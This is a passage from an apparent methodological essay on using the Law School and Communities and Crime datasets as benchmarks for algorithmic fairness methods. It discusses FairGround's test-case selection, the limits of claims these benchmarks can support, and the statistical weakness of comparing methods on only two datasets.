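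Anyone can download the two datasets and check a published result. Their numerical outcomes are also useful, though FairGround's experiments convert every target to a yes-or-no label. The law data have many rows, few columns, a modest gap in predictions and features that reveal race only weakly. The crime data have fewer rows, more columns, a larger gap and features that reveal race more strongly. This contrast helps in testing, because a method that needs many records should do worse on the crime data, and one that has to infer the group should do worse on the law data.

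FairGround provides some independent support for this defence. Simson and colleagues used a program to select test cases on which fairness methods behave as differently as possible. Of the 22 cases it chose, one comes from the Law School data and two from versions of Communities and Crime. However, the law case compares men with women, and the crime cases group communities by the share of Asian residents and the share of residents aged 12 to 21. The selection therefore supports keeping the datasets in a varied collection, but provides little evidence about the comparisons between black and white groups that most papers make.

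As benchmarks, the datasets can support claims such as "this program leaves a smaller gap than that one at the same error" or "this program needs more than 100 communities to train on". They can also refute general claims. For example, a single failure is enough to disprove the claim that a method always preserves accuracy. But the datasets can't support the claim that law schools could remove racial gaps in admissions with almost no downside, or that a corrected crime model would make policing fair. Those claims require records of the people the decision would affect and evidence of how it affects them.

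Two datasets are also too few to show that one method is generally better than another. If two methods are equally good and chance decides which does better on each dataset, a given method will do better on both a quarter of the time. *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* uses a stronger design for numerical outcomes. It selects 21 datasets from a list of 105 by fixed rules before training any fairness method, so nobody can drop a dataset because a favoured method did badly on it. If two methods were equally good, a given one would do better on 15 or more of 21 independent datasets only about 4 percent of the time.
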